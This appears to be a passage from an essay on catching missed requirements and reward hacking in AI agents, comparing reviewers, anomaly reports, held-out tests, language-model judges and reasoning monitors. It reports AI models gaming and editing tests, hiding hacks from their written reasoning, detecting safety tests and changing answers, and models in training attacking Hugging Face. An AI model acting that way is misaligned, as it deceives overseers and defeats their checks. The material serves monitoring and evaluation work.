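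Suppose two colleagues separately list whatever the instruction leaves out. The first finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, with six on both lists, so together they have found 16. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many gaps both have missed. Biologists catch some of the animals in an area, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. Researchers first applied the method to software inspections in 1992, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

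The second reviewer's list acts as the second catch. The first reviewer found six of its ten gaps, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the gaps, her 12 imply a total of 20, which leaves four unseen. In general, if the reviewers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ gaps with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The formula assumes that every gap is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the instruction has 40 gaps, five obvious and 35 obscure. Both reviewers find all five obvious gaps. The first also finds seven obscure ones and the second finds five. One obscure gap is on both lists, as expected by chance (7 × 5 / 35). The lists again contain 12 and 10 gaps with six in common, so the estimate is still 20, but the reviewers have missed 24 gaps instead of four. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious gaps, which makes both reviewers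 look more thorough than they are.

This error can be large. The analysts in Madrid tended to omit the same elements from their reports. Two typical reports on the recycling plant each contained 42% of the elements and together contained 58%. From those figures, the formula gives a total of about 35 elements, but there were actually 51.

Real inspections show the same bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2000) tested several versions of the method on inspections of requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough. The paper recommends a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also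 found underestimates and reduced them with a correction based on experience.

An estimate of the number of defects can help a team decide whether to inspect again, even if the estimate is too low. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a review in which inspections found only 57% of defects in code and design documents on average. In its simulations of code inspections by two people, using the best capture-recapture model to decide whether to inspect again worked better than the usual practice of never inspecting again. Because the method tends to underestimate, a high estimate is a good reason to inspect again, but many defects may remain even when the estimate is low.

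Requirements are harder to inspect than code because, as El-Emam and Laitenberger point out, there is no earlier specification to check them against. Reviewers can rely only on what they know, and no version of the formula can count gaps that none of them could have noticed. If the manager's instruction also had ten emergent requirements, the two lists and the estimate would be the same.

People or models can review a prompt, a reward function or a test suite for an AI system in the same way, but somebody has to remove the false alarms from their lists before estimating the total number of gaps. Copies of a single model would make poor reviewers because they would probably overlook the same gaps. If two copies each listed the same 12 gaps, the estimate would be 12 in total, even if both had missed others.

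### Recording surprises, including harmless ones

Anomaly reports can reveal a requirement that no specification mentions, as about one in ten of the spacecraft reports did.

The method works best if people keep the reports that seem mistaken. A false alarm shows that somebody expected the system to behave differently, and that expectation may be a requirement missing from the specification. Near misses, in which a system does something risky that happens to cause no harm, are useful for the same reason. The forms that Glass studied had a box for software that was not in error, and he left out the reports with that box marked, which made sense in a study of errors.

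In at least five runs of the coding benchmark *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed. The program was correct, and the researchers think that training had taught the model to tidy up test files it had written itself. The deletions are a false alarm for gaming, but they reveal an implicit requirement that an agent should leave other people's files alone.

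In another run, Gemini edited the test script because it thought the script handled input and output wrongly. Its program was also correct under the original script. This was a near miss, since an agent that edits its own test could also make a wrong program pass. A team that investigated only wrong programs would not have looked at either case.

Organisations already investigate serious AI incidents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), links to investigations of two such incidents, one of which happened during the institute's own testing. A closer equivalent of the spacecraft reports would also cover runs that were odd but not serious.

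A tester who looks only at scores will not be surprised by a high one. People can read only a few of a busy agent's runs, so it makes sense for those few to include some of the highest-scoring ones. Even then, they will miss requirements that nobody expects the system to meet and any gaming that leaves the work looking normal.

### Checking assumptions while the system runs

Engineers who know which assumption might fail can monitor it instead of waiting for the system to behave unexpectedly. In 1995, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed requirements monitoring, which collects evidence from a running system about whether it still meets its requirements.

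*Object-Oriented Graceful Evolution Monitors*, a later proposal, begins with the assumptions people have made about the requirements. Engineers look for obstacles to each assumption and assess how each would affect the running system. They then resolve, monitor or ignore each obstacle. The monitoring logs help developers decide what kind of correction the system needs.

In Jackson's lift example, an extra sensor could measure how far the car travels after the motor stops and alert the owner to the problem with the new car before many passengers trip.

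At the support desk, the assumption to monitor is that a closed ticket means a solved problem. Each week, the manager could call 50 randomly chosen customers whose tickets the agent had closed. If the agent left 10% of problems unsolved, she would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of reaching at least one customer with an unsolved problem. If it left 1% unsolved, the chance would be about 40% in one week and 87% over four weeks. She should keep the results out of the agent's score, because otherwise they would become another proxy and she would lose her independent check.

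The evidence for this method is thin. *Object-Oriented Graceful Evolution Monitors* demonstrates its approach on a synthetic example, which can show how a monitor works but not how many failures monitors catch in practice. People can also monitor only the assumptions that someone has stated. The method is therefore a good defence against a stated assumption that later becomes false, but it offers no protection against one that nobody realised they were making.

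AI developers partly avoid this limit by using language models as monitors. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions or strategies, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. Typically, one model reads another's actions and written reasoning.

Such a monitor does not need a separate rule for every assumption. Because it has learned what support desks are for, it could flag an agent that closes unread tickets. It is much less likely to have learned which of this company's customers say "fine, thanks" when they have given up, so it can help more with implicit requirements than with tacit ones.

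### Held-out tests and language-model judges

Once an agent has finished a task, developers can run tests it never saw, or ask a language model to judge whether it gamed the task. *EvilGenie* compares these two methods on 154 difficult programming problems. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests (ten at most) and gave the rest to three commercial coding agents. A person reviewed the work if it failed only the held-out tests, if the agent had changed the test files, or if any of five language-model judges found the work suspicious.

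Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test.

| What the human reviewer found | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| A shortcut that worked for some inputs but not in general | 3 |
| An honest program that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest program that missed an unusual case | 1 |

A failed held-out test is therefore a good reason to look at a program, but it does not prove gaming. The held-out tests also missed three programs by Claude that passed every test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem. Glass's argument explains why. The researchers had picked the held-out tests at random from the same set as the visible ones, so any case missing from that set was missing from both.

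The judge models received the problem and the finished program, but not the tests. When the tests were unambiguous, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, made no errors. The much older GPT-3.5 missed four cases. The comparison included only 12 cases of gaming, so small differences between judges mean little.

On the nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, GPT-5, acting as the judge, raised two false alarms and missed two cases. Both missed cases involved a test with a wrong expected answer. The judge couldn't see that test, so it could easily have taken the program for an honest mistake. Showing judges the tests might help.

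"No known case" does not rule out cases that every method missed. People checked only some of the programs that raised no suspicion, so such a case probably never entered the count. Capture-recapture has the same problem with gaps that no reviewer can see.

False alarms become a serious problem when gaming is rare. *EvilGenie* compares its judge with one that METR used on GPT-5's runs, which most likely involved more complex tasks. Both judges missed 16.7% of the gamed runs, but METR's flagged 4.6% of honest runs and *EvilGenie*'s flagged 1%. METR found gaming in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. The table shows how each judge would classify 1,000 runs at that rate.

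| | 1% false alarms | 4.6% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gamed runs flagged, out of 23 | 19 | 19 |
| Honest runs flagged, out of 977 | 10 | 45 |
| Share of flagged runs that were gamed | 66% | 30% |

If only one run in 1,000 were gamed, METR's judge would flag about 46 honest runs and might still miss the gamed one. A developer who uses a judge on everyday work therefore needs people to review the flagged runs, or a second method to narrow the list.

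Judges also seem to do worse on larger programs. *ImpossibleBench* found them substantially less accurate on SWE-bench than on short problems. Measured rates of gaming depend on what counts as gaming. In *EvilGenie*, GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as strict reward hacking, and 25.3% when shortcuts that work only for some inputs were included. On a set of Anthropic's own tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 failed held-out tests 5% of the time and triggered Anthropic's automatic classifier 14% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, both methods gave 1%.

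*EvilGenie* relied on a single GPT-5 judge when it tested ten models in a common setup, because it had found judges much more effective than held-out tests. It still suggests held-out tests as a cheap first filter for large studies. Such a filter would miss some shortcuts, as well as failed attempts at gaming. In a few runs, Claude tried to game the tests but failed even the visible ones.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

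A finished program often does not show whether a fault was deliberate. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes tell a plan to pass a faulty test from an honest mistake. However, the written reasoning may leave things out, and training can make these omissions more common.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

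| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the 26% rise is a fair measure of gaming, every 100 reward hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have found about a tenth less gaming, although gaming had risen by about a quarter. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have been even less accurate.

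This was one small training run, which did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, so the penalty is the most likely cause. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Even at the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning, so the reasoning was worth reading. It may be less useful with other models. Cheng notes that Gemini models have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, though this doesn't show that they use that control to leave things out. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra can do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence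 of steps, which could leave less for a monitor to read.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible as they tested new models before release. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### User complaints and staged release

Users discover some gaps that everyone involved in a project has missed. *The case of the missed requirement* describes a company whose new software tracked kits of equipment. About two weeks after its release, a user called to say she couldn't find the screen for sending parts of one kit to different sites, but the software had no such screen. More than half of the users had taken part in the requirements sessions, but nobody had mentioned splitting kits, probably because they seldom did it. Adding the function took more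 than a week, and the developers then had to import the records that users had meanwhile kept in spreadsheets and on paper.

The user noticed this gap because it stopped her from working. Users are less likely to complain about a fault they cannot see, or one they enjoy. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o more flattering did well in a limited trial because testers liked its answers.

Developers can limit the damage from such faults by releasing a system to a few users first, but a small trial also produces few complaints. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, and one affected user in 50 complains. In a trial of 10,000 conversations, the fault would affect about ten people, and developers would have about an 18% chance of receiving any complaints. In a full release with ten million conversations, it would affect about 10,000 people and produce about 200 complaints. The trial is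 therefore most useful if developers look for problems themselves, for example by reading a sample of the conversations, instead of waiting for complaints.

AI companies can also monitor a model while only their own staff are using it. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI runs fixed tests, monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents look for misbehaviour. Fixed tests are not enough because OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

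The forum post *why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task depended partly on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was. A test that looks closely supervised may therefore underestimate how often a model will game ordinary tasks, which makes observation during real use more valuable.

However, problems that surface only when customers use a system may be caught too late. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge while developers are still building the models. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still in training, so a cautious release to customers would not have prevented the attack.

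### Combining the methods

The table compares how the methods deal with the three kinds of problem that are hardest to catch.

| Method | Requirement nobody has thought of | Fault users cannot see | Gaming the system conceals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reviewers | No | Yes, if a reviewer knows the requirement | Only by finding the gap beforehand |
| Anomaly reports | Yes, if its absence surprises someone | Yes, if staff inspect the work | Rarely |
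| Run-time monitoring of assumptions | No | Yes, if someone stated the assumption | Yes, if the system cannot affect the measurement |
| Held-out tests | No | Yes, if a test covers it | Yes, if a test covers it |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes, from general knowledge | Yes | Only if the work shows signs of it |
| Written reasoning | Sometimes | Yes, if the model mentions it | No |
| Complaints and staged release | Yes, if it causes trouble for someone | Rarely | Only if users notice the effects |

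A second method helps most if it catches the cases the first one misses. Suppose a judge misses one in six gamed runs and a second method misses half of all gamed runs. If their failures are independent, together they miss one in 12. But if the second method catches only runs that the judge also catches, they still miss one in six. If the second method is another judge built on a similar model, the combined miss rate is likely to be closer to one in six.

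The manager would therefore probably learn more from calling customers than from having a second model read the agent's replies, because the calls do not depend on the agent's account of its work or on how convincing its replies look. If she asks only whether the problem is solved, she will find out about the requirement she forgot to write down. If she also asks what else went wrong, customers abroad can tell her that they want to reopen a ticket without explaining the problem again.
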